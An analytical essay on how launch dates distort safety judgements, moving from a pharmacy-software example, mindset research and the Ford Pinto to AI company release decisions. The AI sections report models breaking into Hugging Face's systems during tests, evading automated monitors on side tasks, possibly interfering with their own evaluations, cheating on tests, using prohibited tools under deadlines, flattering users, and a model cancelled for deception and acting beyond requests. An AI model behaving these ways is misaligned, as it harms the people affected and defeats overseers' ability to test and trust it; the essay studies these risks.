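The test lead might never have noticed the problem, just as nobody noticed the eleven late flags that the score sheet counted as passes. She might have noticed the warfarin miss and explained it away, for example as a brief network fault in the test lab. She might have felt uneasy and not looked into why. Or she might have known that the tests did not support what she signed.

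| State of mind | Risk she would estimate in confidence | Traces from before the release |
|---|---|---|
| Never noticed the problem | Low | Signs of the fault in the logs, but no note or message about them |
| Noticed it and explained it away | Low | A written explanation that nobody checked |
| Felt a doubt and did not pursue it | Higher than her summary implies, or she declines to answer | A question she dropped, or a follow-up test she cancelled |
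| Knew the verdict was unsupported | High, or low with nothing to back it up | Private messages that contradict the summary, or passes for tests nobody ran |

None of these signs is conclusive. People who fear a lawsuit also avoid writing notes, so a lack of notes is better evidence of an oversight if the same person recorded and acted on other equally serious faults. An explanation may be correct, so the warning sign is that nobody checked it when checking was easy. If a network fault could turn a correct flag into a miss, it could have spoiled other results too. A tester who really suspected the network would look up its records for that afternoon.

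A person can know that a safety judgement is unsupported and still believe it. If the test lead marks the three unstarted tests as complete, she lies about the testing, but she may sincerely believe that the program would have passed them. If so, she could truthfully say after the patient's death that she had thought the program was safe. Investigators should therefore ask separately whether she believed the program was safe and whether she believed the evidence showed it.

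### How a short test misleads an honest team

A team can be wrong without overlooking or explaining away anything, because a short test may give it nothing to notice. Suppose the program might have a fault that makes it miss one dangerous prescription in 1,000. If it does, the chance of n trials in a row without a miss is 0.999^n, which is 74% for 300 trials and 5% for 3,000. By Bayes' rule, the team's belief in the fault after n clean trials should be

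P(fault) = q × 0.999^n / (q × 0.999^n + 1 − q)

where q is its belief before testing. If the team starts from even odds, so that q = 0.5, the probability of the fault falls to about 5% after 3,000 clean trials but only to 43% after 300.

If 100 faulty and 100 sound products of this kind each go through 300 trials, about 74 of the faulty ones will show no misses, as will all the sound ones. All 174 teams can truthfully write "passed", though 74 of them will be releasing a faulty product. With 3,000 trials each, only about five faulty products would pass along with the 100 sound ones. A manager who reads only the word "passed" can't tell whether a product went through 300 trials or 3,000.

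Teams rarely start from even odds. A confident team that starts out believing there is a 10% chance of the fault should still put the chance at nearly 8% after 300 clean trials. Its confidence comes almost entirely from what it believed before the test, but the team may well attribute that confidence to the test.

It may be years before lost sales lead the company to correct the mistake. If a pharmacy handles 20 dangerous combinations a month, the program will miss one there about once every four years, and the pharmacist might not notice. Across 1,000 such pharmacies, it would miss about 20 a month.

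The calculation is valid only if the trials resemble real use. If the program fails only when a prescription gives the antifungal's brand name, 3,000 trials with generic names won't reveal the fault.

A person's place in the company can affect whether the mistake is honest. If the test lead cut the planned 3,000 trials to 300 to meet the date, she knew that the test had become weaker, but the head of product, who saw only "passed", didn't know this. A team that follows the stopping rule also accepts some remaining risk, but it has worked out roughly how much.

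### From whether to release to how

A commitment to a date may also change how people reason about the evidence they have. *Why We Thought That Action Mind-Sets Affect Illusions of Control* (Gollwitzer, 2003) restates Gollwitzer and Kinney's 1989 hypothesis that people judge their control over an outcome accurately while they are choosing a goal (a deliberative mindset), but become too optimistic when they are planning how to carry out a goal they have chosen (an implemental mindset). In one test, participants tried to switch on a light that came on regardless of what they did. When it came on often, those who had been planning a project believed they were controlling it, while those who had been weighing up a decision did not.

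According to *Mindset Theory* (Gollwitzer and Keller, 2016), the change happens when people make a decision and start planning when, where and how to act on it. From then on, they give more weight to the pros than to the cons. The pharmacy company reached that point in January, when it announced the launch date. The mindsets before and after a decision also carry over to unrelated tasks, according to *Mindsets affect risk perception* (Keller and Gollwitzer, 2017). Planning a launch might therefore affect how the test lead interprets a test result.

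In *Effects of Mindset on Positive Illusions*, Taylor and Gollwitzer (1995) tested whether the change affects people's sense of danger. They asked some students to list the pros and cons of a personal decision they hadn't made, such as whether to go to graduate school. Others listed five steps towards a project they had already decided on, and when, where and how they would take each one. A third group did neither exercise. All the students then rated how likely various misfortunes were to happen to them and to the average student. The scores below are the rating for the average student minus the rating for themselves, so zero means a student felt no safer than the average student.

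| Misfortunes | Weighing a decision | No exercise | Planning a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five mixed risks (first study) | 6.00 | 6.05 | 9.71 |
| Four controllable risks, such as a drinking problem (second study) | 3.41 | 3.10 | 8.26 |
| Four uncontrollable risks, such as diabetes (second study) | 2.35 | 2.97 | 5.03 |

Planning made students feel safer, especially from risks they thought they could control. These students were also in a better mood, but the difference in perceived risk remained when the researchers adjusted for mood. Students who weighed a decision felt about as safe as those who did neither exercise, and both groups still thought they were safer than average. If this applies to product teams, asking a team to list pros and cons might reduce its optimism to the usual level but not below it.

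The students had no obvious reason to lie about their risk of diabetes, so these results are fairly good evidence that planning changes what people sincerely believe. But the score would also rise if planning made students think other people were in more danger, so a higher score doesn't prove that they underrated their own risks. They were also judging their own futures rather than a danger to customers.

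In a third study, Taylor and Gollwitzer asked 80 students in Munich to think about either an undecided question or a project they had already chosen. Those with a project had to ask themselves whether they had made the right choice, much as a company reconsiders its plan at a release gate. Students who were still undecided reported slightly more cons than pros, 1.85 to 1.65 on average. Those who had chosen a project but not started reported five times as many pros as cons, 1.20 to 0.24. Those who had already started showed a similar imbalance, 0.62 to 0.14, but gave much less thought to whether the project was worthwhile.

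Part of this imbalance may exist simply because people usually choose projects with more pros than cons, so students with a project had fewer cons to report. The first two studies avoid this problem because the misfortunes had nothing to do with the students' projects.

Planning may also make people underestimate how long their work will take. In *The Role of Deliberative Versus Implemental Mindsets in Time Prediction*, a study of 151 people, those in an implemental mindset expected to finish their personal goals sooner than those in a deliberative one. A test lead absorbed in launch plans might therefore honestly believe that the three unstarted tests will fit into nine days.

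In Taylor and Gollwitzer's experiments, planning a chosen project made people optimistic even though nobody imposed a deadline on them. A team that has decided to release its program "when it is ready" might be just as optimistic as one with a fixed date. Postponing the launch to 22 May might not make anyone more realistic, because the team would still have decided to release.

### Failing to see an ethical issue, and lying

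A goal might also affect whether people see that they are making an ethical choice. Barsky (2008), whose theory Ordóñez and colleagues summarize, proposes that goals make ethical issues harder to recognize and encourage moral disengagement, in which people persuade themselves that their usual moral standards don't apply. The test lead might treat the warfarin miss as an item to close by Friday without seeing it as a decision about how much danger patients should face. Or she might see the danger but tell herself that checking prescriptions is the pharmacist's responsibility. Barsky's article develops a theory from earlier research, so it doesn't show how often either happens.

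In a 2004 experiment by Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, people just short of a goal were especially likely to misreport their results. This fits less easily with the idea that people fail to see what they are doing. If goals only hid the ethical issue, people far below the goal should have misreported about as often as people just below it. The pattern suggests that people knew their real result and what a small lie would gain them. Some of the misreporting could still be wishful marking, since someone who needs one more point has a reason to count a doubtful answer as correct.

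Real companies provide clearer examples. Ordóñez and colleagues describe how employees of Miniscribe, a disk drive maker, shipped customers bricks in place of disk drives in the late 1980s to meet shipping targets. Narrowed attention can't explain that substitution. At Bausch and Lomb, employees reported sales that never happened.

A person can know that a figure is false and still not see an ethical issue. If the pass mark were 500 out of 500, the test lead might write 500 instead of 499 and think of it as rounding. Proof that she knew the real figure would show that her report was false, but not that she thought she was doing anything wrong. Barsky drew on the 2004 experiment to develop his theory.

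People can deceive themselves more easily about a safety verdict than about a test score, because "safe enough" depends on what risk they find acceptable, while the number of completed tests can be checked. Investigators are therefore more likely to prove a deliberate lie about dates and test totals than about the verdict itself. Ordóñez and colleagues list lax oversight, financial rewards for meeting targets and a weak commitment to ethics among the conditions that make goals more likely to lead to cheating. A launch bonus that depends on numbers nobody else checks would combine the first two.

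### What Ford knew about the Pinto

Ordóñez and colleagues write that Ford employees first overlooked safety testing on the Pinto, and that executives later chose to face lawsuits rather than repair the car because lawsuits would cost less. Both claims have problems.

Ford crashed Pinto prototypes during development to test the fuel system, according to *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), a California Court of Appeal ruling on a fatal Pinto fire. Prototypes struck from behind at 21 miles per hour leaked more fuel than a proposed federal standard would have allowed. Some versions with a modified or better protected tank passed. Engineers sent the results up the chain of command to the officials who approved production, so those officials can't simply have failed to notice the problem.

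The calculation is real, but the legal scholar Gary Schwartz pointed out that it concerned rollovers, not rear-end collisions in the Pinto. Mother Jones' *11 vs burn death* (1977) reproduces it from a Ford memo. Changing 12.5 million cars and light trucks at $11 each would have cost $137 million. Ford valued the benefits at $49.5 million, for preventing 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700 each. The memo shows that Ford was willing to put a price on lives, which may be why the familiar story is so persuasive, but it doesn't show that anyone used these sums to choose the Pinto's tank.

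The death toll in the familiar story is also doubtful. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) accused Ford of knowingly selling a firetrap and estimated that Pinto crashes had caused at least 500 burn deaths. Ordóñez and colleagues put the number at 53. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) reports figures that Schwartz collected in 1991 for his critique of the story. The Pinto's overall death rate was 8.7% below the subcompact average in 1975 and 4.7% below in 1976. But in a separate comparison of rear-end crashes with fire, the Pinto's death rate was about 22% higher than that of other small cars (2.74 against 2.24). That comparison included the Volkswagen Beetle, which had no fuel tank at the back, and some later Pintos that Ford had improved.

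A Ford manager could therefore have honestly thought that the Pinto was about as safe as other small cars, even though it was worse in one kind of crash. The figures come from years after Ford approved the design, so they can't show that anyone did think this.

The best evidence that Ford decided knowingly comes from Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had been in charge of crash testing. He testified that top managers knew the tank could rupture at low speeds, with a significant risk of death, and went ahead to save money. He also recalled that two engineers had worried about the fuel system during development and had complained that managers would not accept design changes that cost money. If he remembered correctly, the engineers' doubts had reached someone senior, and Ford had not acted on them.

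Other evidence supports Copp, but the Court of Appeal had to interpret conflicting evidence in favour of the side that had won at trial. Its account is therefore what a jury could reasonably have believed, not an independent finding about what happened. The court also cites a report on the savings from postponing repairs, which went to a meeting in April 1971, after the Pinto had gone on sale. That report is better evidence of why Ford left the car unchanged than of why it released the car.

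The jury's verdict also leaves open whether Ford's managers were sincere. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million, and Ford argued on appeal that the evidence did not prove malice. The California Supreme Court had held in a drunk-driving case that malice can include a "conscious disregard" of probable danger. By that standard, a manager could act with malice while sincerely believing that a cheap car was worth the risk.

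In *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, Lee and Ermann (1999) argue from original documents and interviews that Ford never made a "decision" to sell an unsafe car. They attribute the Pinto to the routine work of separate departments, within a wider network that included the rest of the industry and its regulators. Ford's executives formally approved the car, so this argument holds only if they did not believe it was unsafe. The central disagreement is about what they believed, since Copp testified that they knew of a significant risk.

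The schedule probably mattered, whatever the executives believed. *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (Gioia, 2013; first published in 1992) reports that Ford developed the Pinto in about 25 months, when the industry average was 43. To save time, Ford began making the production tools before the design work was complete. By the time crash tests exposed the weak tank, the basic design was already settled. The rush had made the problem more expensive to fix, even for managers who fully understood it.

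### The recall coordinator who owned a Pinto

Dennis Gioia joined Ford in 1972, after the Pinto had gone on sale, and became the company's field recall coordinator in 1973, so he knows first-hand how it handled reports of fires but not how it made the design decisions. He took over about 100 active recall campaigns, and a colleague told him that they had time only to "put out the big fires and spit on the little ones."

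When the first few reports of burning Pintos arrived, Gioia did not see a problem. He looked for faults that occurred often or had an obvious cause, and these reports showed no fault of either kind. One report contained photographs of a car in which several people had died, which disturbed him, but he filed it without marking it as special.

Later Gioia saw a burned-out Pinto at a Ford depot, was horrified, and asked his department to consider a recall. His colleagues wondered why he had brought it up, and everyone, including Gioia, voted against it. When the department learned of the old crash tests, it compared the Pinto with rival cars and found the Pinto "merely the worst of a bad lot", and Gioia again voted against a recall.

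Gioia's account includes three of the four states of mind. He first failed to recognize the reports as a problem, then felt a doubt that he gave up after one meeting, and finally helped to explain away the crash tests by comparing the Pinto with other cars. He doesn't describe the fourth state, knowing that the verdict was unsupported. These changes took place in less than two years, and investigators who asked only whether he "knew" about the fires would miss them.

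Gioia explains his behaviour with the idea of a script, a mental template people use to recognise a situation and decide how to respond. Scripts helped him keep up with a large number of cases, but they make it easy to overlook a case that doesn't fit. He thinks his script for recalls contained no ethical questions, and he had learned to suppress his emotions to do the job. Ford's lawyers also discouraged staff from using the word "problem" in public and preferred "condition".

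The strongest evidence that he was sincere is that he owned a Pinto the whole time he was dealing with the fires, and later sold it to his sister. Few people would sell their sister a car they thought was likely to burn. He still owned the car when he cast his second vote, and by then he knew about the crash tests, so the sale is evidence about that vote as well as his earlier beliefs.

Gioia's memories deserve more caution because he wrote them down long after he left Ford, when he was an academic who studied scripts. He admits that his explanation might look self-serving, but some of what he reports is unflattering. He remained convinced for several years that he had voted correctly, and only later decided he should have done everything he could to get the cars off the road.

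Gioia had no launch target to meet when he voted. A heavy workload, fixed criteria for recalls and colleagues who shared them were enough to make an obvious danger look routine to him. His story therefore supports the organizational view better than it supports Ordóñez and colleagues' claim that the Pinto shows the effects of a demanding goal.

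## Release dates and safety testing at AI companies

Staff at AI companies and outside evaluators have to judge a new model before its release, often within weeks, whereas Dennis Gioia judged reports about a car that Ford was already selling. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some outside evaluators said in July 2026 that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks.

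### What a short test window rules out

Evaluators can't always run large tests in the days they get before a release, because several teams often share one connection to the model and the company caps the number of requests. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs, and each team is limited to 250 runs a day. A team with five working days can do 1,250 runs and has a 29% chance of never seeing the dangerous behaviour (0.999 to the power of 1,250). With twenty working days it can do 5,000 runs, and the chance falls below 1%.

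Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two models from the AI company Anthropic, had about a week. Even a three-week window, like the pharmacy team's, is five business days shorter than the European minimum and usually leaves no time to design new tests or re-run failed ones.

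Re-running failed tests may matter most. An AI agent can fail a hacking task because it can't hack or because the test software crashed. An evaluator who has no time to check the cause records a low score either way, and a low score on a test of dangerous abilities looks reassuring. Charnock and colleagues point out that more time can also correct overestimates of what a model can do.

Companies have reasons to keep the evaluation window short. Staff have to supervise outside evaluators, and a long evaluation may delay the release. The model may also change so much in twenty business days that the results no longer apply to the version customers get. A company could avoid this by leaving the model unchanged while evaluators work, but it would then have to wait for them to finish.

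Evaluators who complain about short testing periods know what they are missing, so narrowed attention doesn't explain their situation. The companies set these periods, which suggests that they knowingly trade thoroughness for speed. But if every recent release has had a one-week evaluation, staff may no longer think of it as a choice. Outsiders don't know how much the people approving a release rely on the evaluators' results, or whether those people realize how little a week of testing can show when it finds no problems. Evaluators may also be reluctant to tell them. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side."

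More testing time would not solve every problem evaluators describe. Some models recognize tests and cheat on them, and harder tests can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said that a harder version of one cybersecurity test would require buying details of undisclosed software flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each.

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that a model can do harm during training or internal tests, so its release is no longer the most important barrier. He cites a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during OpenAI's own tests. A longer testing period just before release could not have prevented this, because the test itself caused the harm.

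### A model that helped to test itself

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The accompanying safety report, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), describes how staff under time pressure used the model extensively to debug the software for its own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems. Anthropic acknowledges that a model with harmful aims could interfere with the tests meant to expose it.

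Anthropic thinks this was not a significant risk with Opus 4.6 because it believes that models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and it found no evidence of such goals in this model. But the lack of evidence is less reassuring if the model helped run the tests meant to find it.

Suppose there is a 2% chance before testing that a model has such goals, and the tests would expose 90% of the models that do. By Bayes' rule, a clean result lowers the chance to 0.2%. If a model with such goals could hide half of the results that would otherwise expose it, a clean result lowers the chance only to 1.1%, which is still small but more than five times as high as 0.2%.

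Anthropic also had evidence that would have been harder for Opus 4.6 to influence, including tests by Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. But it found that the model was better than its predecessor at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors. This ability makes the lack of visible interference weaker evidence that none occurred, though it doesn't show that the model tends to hide things. Anthropic judged that none of its findings were serious enough to affect the release.

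An ordinary programming mistake seems more likely than sabotage. Suppose a grading program keeps crashing on very long test runs, and the model fixes it by leaving those runs out. If the dangerous behaviour appears only after hours of work, the fix removes the evidence. An engineer with only an hour to check the change sees that the program now works and moves on. Anthropic warns that when development is rushed, "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

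A knowing trade-off best fits the February release, because Anthropic's staff recognized the risk, wrote it down, judged it small and released the model. The warning about future releases is closer to the attention view, though that risk would become an organizational problem if staff got used to approving code they hadn't understood. Anthropic doesn't say in that section where the time pressure came from, how many of the model's changes staff checked, or whether anyone asked for more time. The disclosure is still useful evidence because the company wrote it without a known accident to explain.

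The organizational view fits another part of the same report better. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous abilities, requires the company to add protections when a model reaches certain levels of ability. One level is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic had set scores on short tasks below which it could easily rule this out. Opus 4.6 roughly reached those scores, so the company relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey. None of the 16 employees surveyed thought the model could do the whole job with current or near-future tools, although some thought it might with sufficiently powerful ones.

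This resembles the shifting safety criteria that Feynman described at NASA. Anthropic's change may be justified, since short tasks are a poor substitute for months of research. Anthropic also prepared the additional risk report that its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. It published that report on 10 February, so customers and critics could not read it before the launch. The employees surveyed may have been sincere, but they all worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

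### AI agents under deadlines

Experiments suggest that AI agents, like staff, can become less careful under pressure, which matters if they help to run safety tests. In *PropensityBench* (2025), Sehwag and colleagues gave agents a task, an approved tool and a more effective tool that the rules prohibited. As the pressure increased, for example through shorter deadlines, many models used the prohibited tool more often. The models differed widely, and deadlines were only one of several kinds of pressure.

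The four views concern what people notice and believe, so they don't carry over directly to AI agents, which don't get tired, have no bonus to lose, and usually learn of a deadline only from their instructions. But an engineer who tells an agent that the results are due tonight might get a less careful test without asking for one. These experiments used invented scenarios, and it is unclear how often anything similar happens when agents work on real safety evaluations.

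### Three earlier cases at OpenAI

Complaints about rushed testing at AI companies go back to at least 2024. OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May of that year. In July the *Washington Post*, citing anonymous employees, reported that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began and then squeezed the tests into a single week. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team told the *Post* that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that this wasn't the best way to work.

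The party invitations suggest that the people planning the launch had moved on from whether to release the model to how, a shift that Gollwitzer's research links to more optimistic judgements. They don't prove that OpenAI would have released the model whatever the tests found, because a company can cancel a party. The attention view doesn't fit the employees who complained well, since they had noticed the shortage of time. Senior managers may have knowingly accepted a weaker test or may have thought that a week was enough, and we don't know what they would have done after a bad result.

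In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023, but some people testing an upcoming model had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the tests. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, and that it was confident in its methods.

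OpenAI and its critics could both be right. Automation speeds up tests that someone has already designed. If the pharmacy team could automate its grading, 300 repeats of the warfarin test might take minutes instead of fifty hours. But automated grading would not prompt anyone to ask whether the program's flags arrived on time. The GPT-4 tester's account suggests that people sometimes need weeks with a model to think of the right question, though one person's recollection can't show how often this happens.

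The case therefore partly supports the defenders of goal setting, who would say that finishing a list of tests by a date is a poor goal for work that depends on finding unknown faults. It is also consistent with a deliberate trade-off, because OpenAI knew its evaluations had become shorter. OpenAI's reply implies that it thought little had been lost, but a company that had knowingly accepted more risk would probably give the same reply.

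Later that April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published an explanation in early May. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Because its release process included no test for sycophancy, OpenAI had only these impressions to weigh against the good scores, and it released the update.

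OpenAI called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions and treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release even when the measurements look good. These changes are close to what Locke and Latham recommend when people neglect something important, so the case fits their view that such harm comes from setting the wrong goal. OpenAI did not blame a deadline, so the case is better evidence about what companies measure than about launch dates.

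The people who approved the update knew the testers were uneasy, and they appear to have explained this away or failed to look into it. They may have sincerely trusted the scores. OpenAI wrote its account after the failure, when a vague comment would seem more significant than it had before. If testers feel uneasy about four updates in ten, including the one in ten that turns out badly, then an update that makes them uneasy has a 25% chance of turning out badly, compared with 10% for updates overall. That difference would justify another look, but not cancelling every update they dislike. Outsiders would need to know how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that caused no trouble to judge whether OpenAI ignored a useful warning.

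### OpenAI stops work on Astra

OpenAI has also held models back. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The framework, first published in December 2023, is OpenAI's written policy on dangerous abilities. A model is at the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

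OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. It could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level, so it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, rather than wait for proof. This put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to continue, unlike during the Starliner mission.

The Hugging Face break-in led to further pauses. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold, as it explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

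| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Announced the two-week training pause and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run under new safety and security requirements |
| 1 September | Placed Astra at the Critical level but judged its safeguards good enough for release |
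| September | Released GPT-6 Astra, followed by GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 28 September | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra |

OpenAI used some of the time to build tests that evaluators usually can't build in a short window. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on an existing test of its ability to exploit known software flaws. The company worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. It also took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in and added decoy targets, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests when OpenAI removed its usual safeguards, but Astra never did.

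The decoy result is good evidence about the kind of failure OpenAI had just experienced, but weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet. OpenAI acknowledged that risks remained and limited access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities at launch.

Outsiders can't tell how much the pauses delayed Astra. The release timing was already unclear before the pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI declared the model fit for release 25 days after the first warning, although it says the security work caused great cost and delay. Its new monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

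The Astra decisions count against any claim that companies under competitive pressure can't see serious warnings. They are consistent with a deliberate trade-off, because new evidence of danger raised the value of waiting and OpenAI waited. They also resemble NASA's decision to ground the shuttle fleet in the summer of 2002, when managers halted flights because of an unfamiliar fault. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at the Critical level, and the organizational view predicts that the tenth will cause less alarm.

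Before the break-in, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the internal work it considered most dangerous and had not covered every training run or test in which models used tools. It later concluded that the safeguards then on its public products would have prevented the incident. Some of its own tests therefore lacked protections that its public products had. Staff may have overlooked this gap or accepted it to save time and computing power, and OpenAI's public accounts fit both explanations.

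The executives' beliefs about the release are also hard to establish. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in August that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they did not always act as intended. Two weeks later OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Both statements can be true, since a model can improve on its predecessors and still misbehave. They show that Altman knew of a problem, but not how large he thought the remaining risk was when OpenAI released Astra.

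### A launch scrapped weeks before its planned date

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them.

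Research on plan continuation suggests that people find it hardest to stop when they are nearly finished, but OpenAI stopped with only weeks to go. The decision is also hard to explain with a simple version of the organizational view. Altman had described the unreleased models as misaligned in August, so staff had had time to get used to some misbehaviour, but they still rejected the model.

The trade-off view offers a plausible explanation for the cancellation. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. With three new products on sale, OpenAI probably had less to lose by cancelling a fourth, which lowers c, the cost of delay in the stopping rule. OpenAI has not said how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short or whether anyone argued for releasing it,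 so it is unclear whether the decision was close.

### Anthropic delays its next model

In August, a few days before OpenAI announced its training pause, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. But Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that by the end of November the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

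Anthropic also postponed its next model's pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay will last at least six weeks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. The delay runs from November to January, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Smaller research projects will continue, and Amodei expects them to make up some, but far from all, of the lost time.

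The period before pretraining is one of the easiest times to delay a model, because the company has not yet spent the money on the main training run and has no finished product waiting for approval. But nobody can test the model yet, so the decision to delay is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would reject a finished model that failed its tests. The pause on general release is more relevant to that question.

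Amodei's stated reason for the delay is consistent with a knowing trade-off in which he now gives safety more weight. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer and that work on preventing harm needed time to catch up. He may have sincerely changed his mind after new evidence, but Anthropic was also under growing criticism. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and the delay was its first major public decision about a model since then.

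Anthropic's actions in January may reveal more about its priorities than the essay does. The company has said that it could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. By then rivals may have released stronger models, which would make waiting harder. If Anthropic begins training on time with the security work unfinished, the January date will have mattered more than the safety and security condition. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, which a company interested only in publicity would have little reason to do.

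### What made it possible to stop

OpenAI had described the Critical level in advance, so staff who were worried about Astra did not have to invent a standard while others waited to launch. Anthropic's policy had no equivalent for cybersecurity in February, so no formal limit required the company to stop when Opus 4.6 scored close to 100% on one of its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic concluded that its existing tests could no longer track progress and that it needed harder ones.

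A written limit helps only while the company keeps it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports that in February Anthropic weakened an earlier promise to pause development if its models became too capable. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, within days of applying the Critical level for the first time. It had good reason, because the framework dated mostly from 2023 and focused too little on dangers during training. But a company that rewrites its rules while a valuable model is waiting can also make them easier to meet, and outsiders will need to compare the old and new versions to see whether OpenAI did so.

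The Hugging Face break-in probably made it easier to argue for delay. A source told Axios that it had started a broader change in how AI companies think about building more capable models safely. The break-in was a stronger warning than a near miss because the models had compromised another company's systems, so OpenAI's researchers no longer had to persuade managers that this could happen.

Pressure from staff and outsiders had also made it harder for OpenAI to carry on. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more of the company's researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already gone. In Congress, lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. Such pressure can give executives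 a reason to delay even if their estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after it announced its delay. Investors may have valued the company's caution, but share prices also move for other reasons, particularly in the first weeks of trading. Amodei still described six weeks as a substantial delay, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waits alone loses part of its lead, but each company loses much less if they all wait for the same six weeks.

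These cases are a biased sample of release decisions. Companies have reason to publicize a delay that makes them look responsible, while journalists mostly hear about rushed releases from unhappy employees. OpenAI confirmed the end of GPT-6.1 Astra only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it earlier that day. Other companies may have quietly dropped models that failed their tests, or released models despite doubts that no employee mentioned to a reporter.

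## Ways to keep a launch date from deciding the safety judgement

OpenAI and Anthropic held models back because their executives chose to, and other executives might have gone ahead. A company can adopt rules that make the decision less reliant on who is in charge, but the right rule depends on why the launch date distorts the safety judgement.

### Helping a busy team notice more

In a premortem, as described in *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007), team members assume that their project has failed and then think of plausible reasons. If the pharmacy team had done this in January, a pharmacist might have said, "The warning came up after I had handed over the drugs," and the team could have added a check for late flags. Klein also expects people with doubts to speak more freely in a premortem, so it could help a test lead who already sees a danger but doesn't dare to mention it.

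The best test of the premortem measured people's confidence in a plan, not how many real faults they found. According to *The premortem*, Veinott and colleagues (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as students who listed its pros and cons, or only its cons. But when students then suggested solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. A team nine days from release could imagine the program failing because of late flags, write "speed up the flags" on a whiteboard and feel reassured without having changed the program. The company could prevent this by requiring a test result for every reason for failure that the premortem produces.

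INSEAD Knowledge's *How managers can curb overconfidence* warns that people whose estimates are already accurate can become too doubtful when they list reasons they might be wrong. Suppose the chance of a serious flaw in the pharmacy program is 5%, but a premortem persuades managers that it is 20%. Using the figures from the stopping rule, they would spend $4m on a week of testing that they think is worth $6m but is worth only $1.5m.

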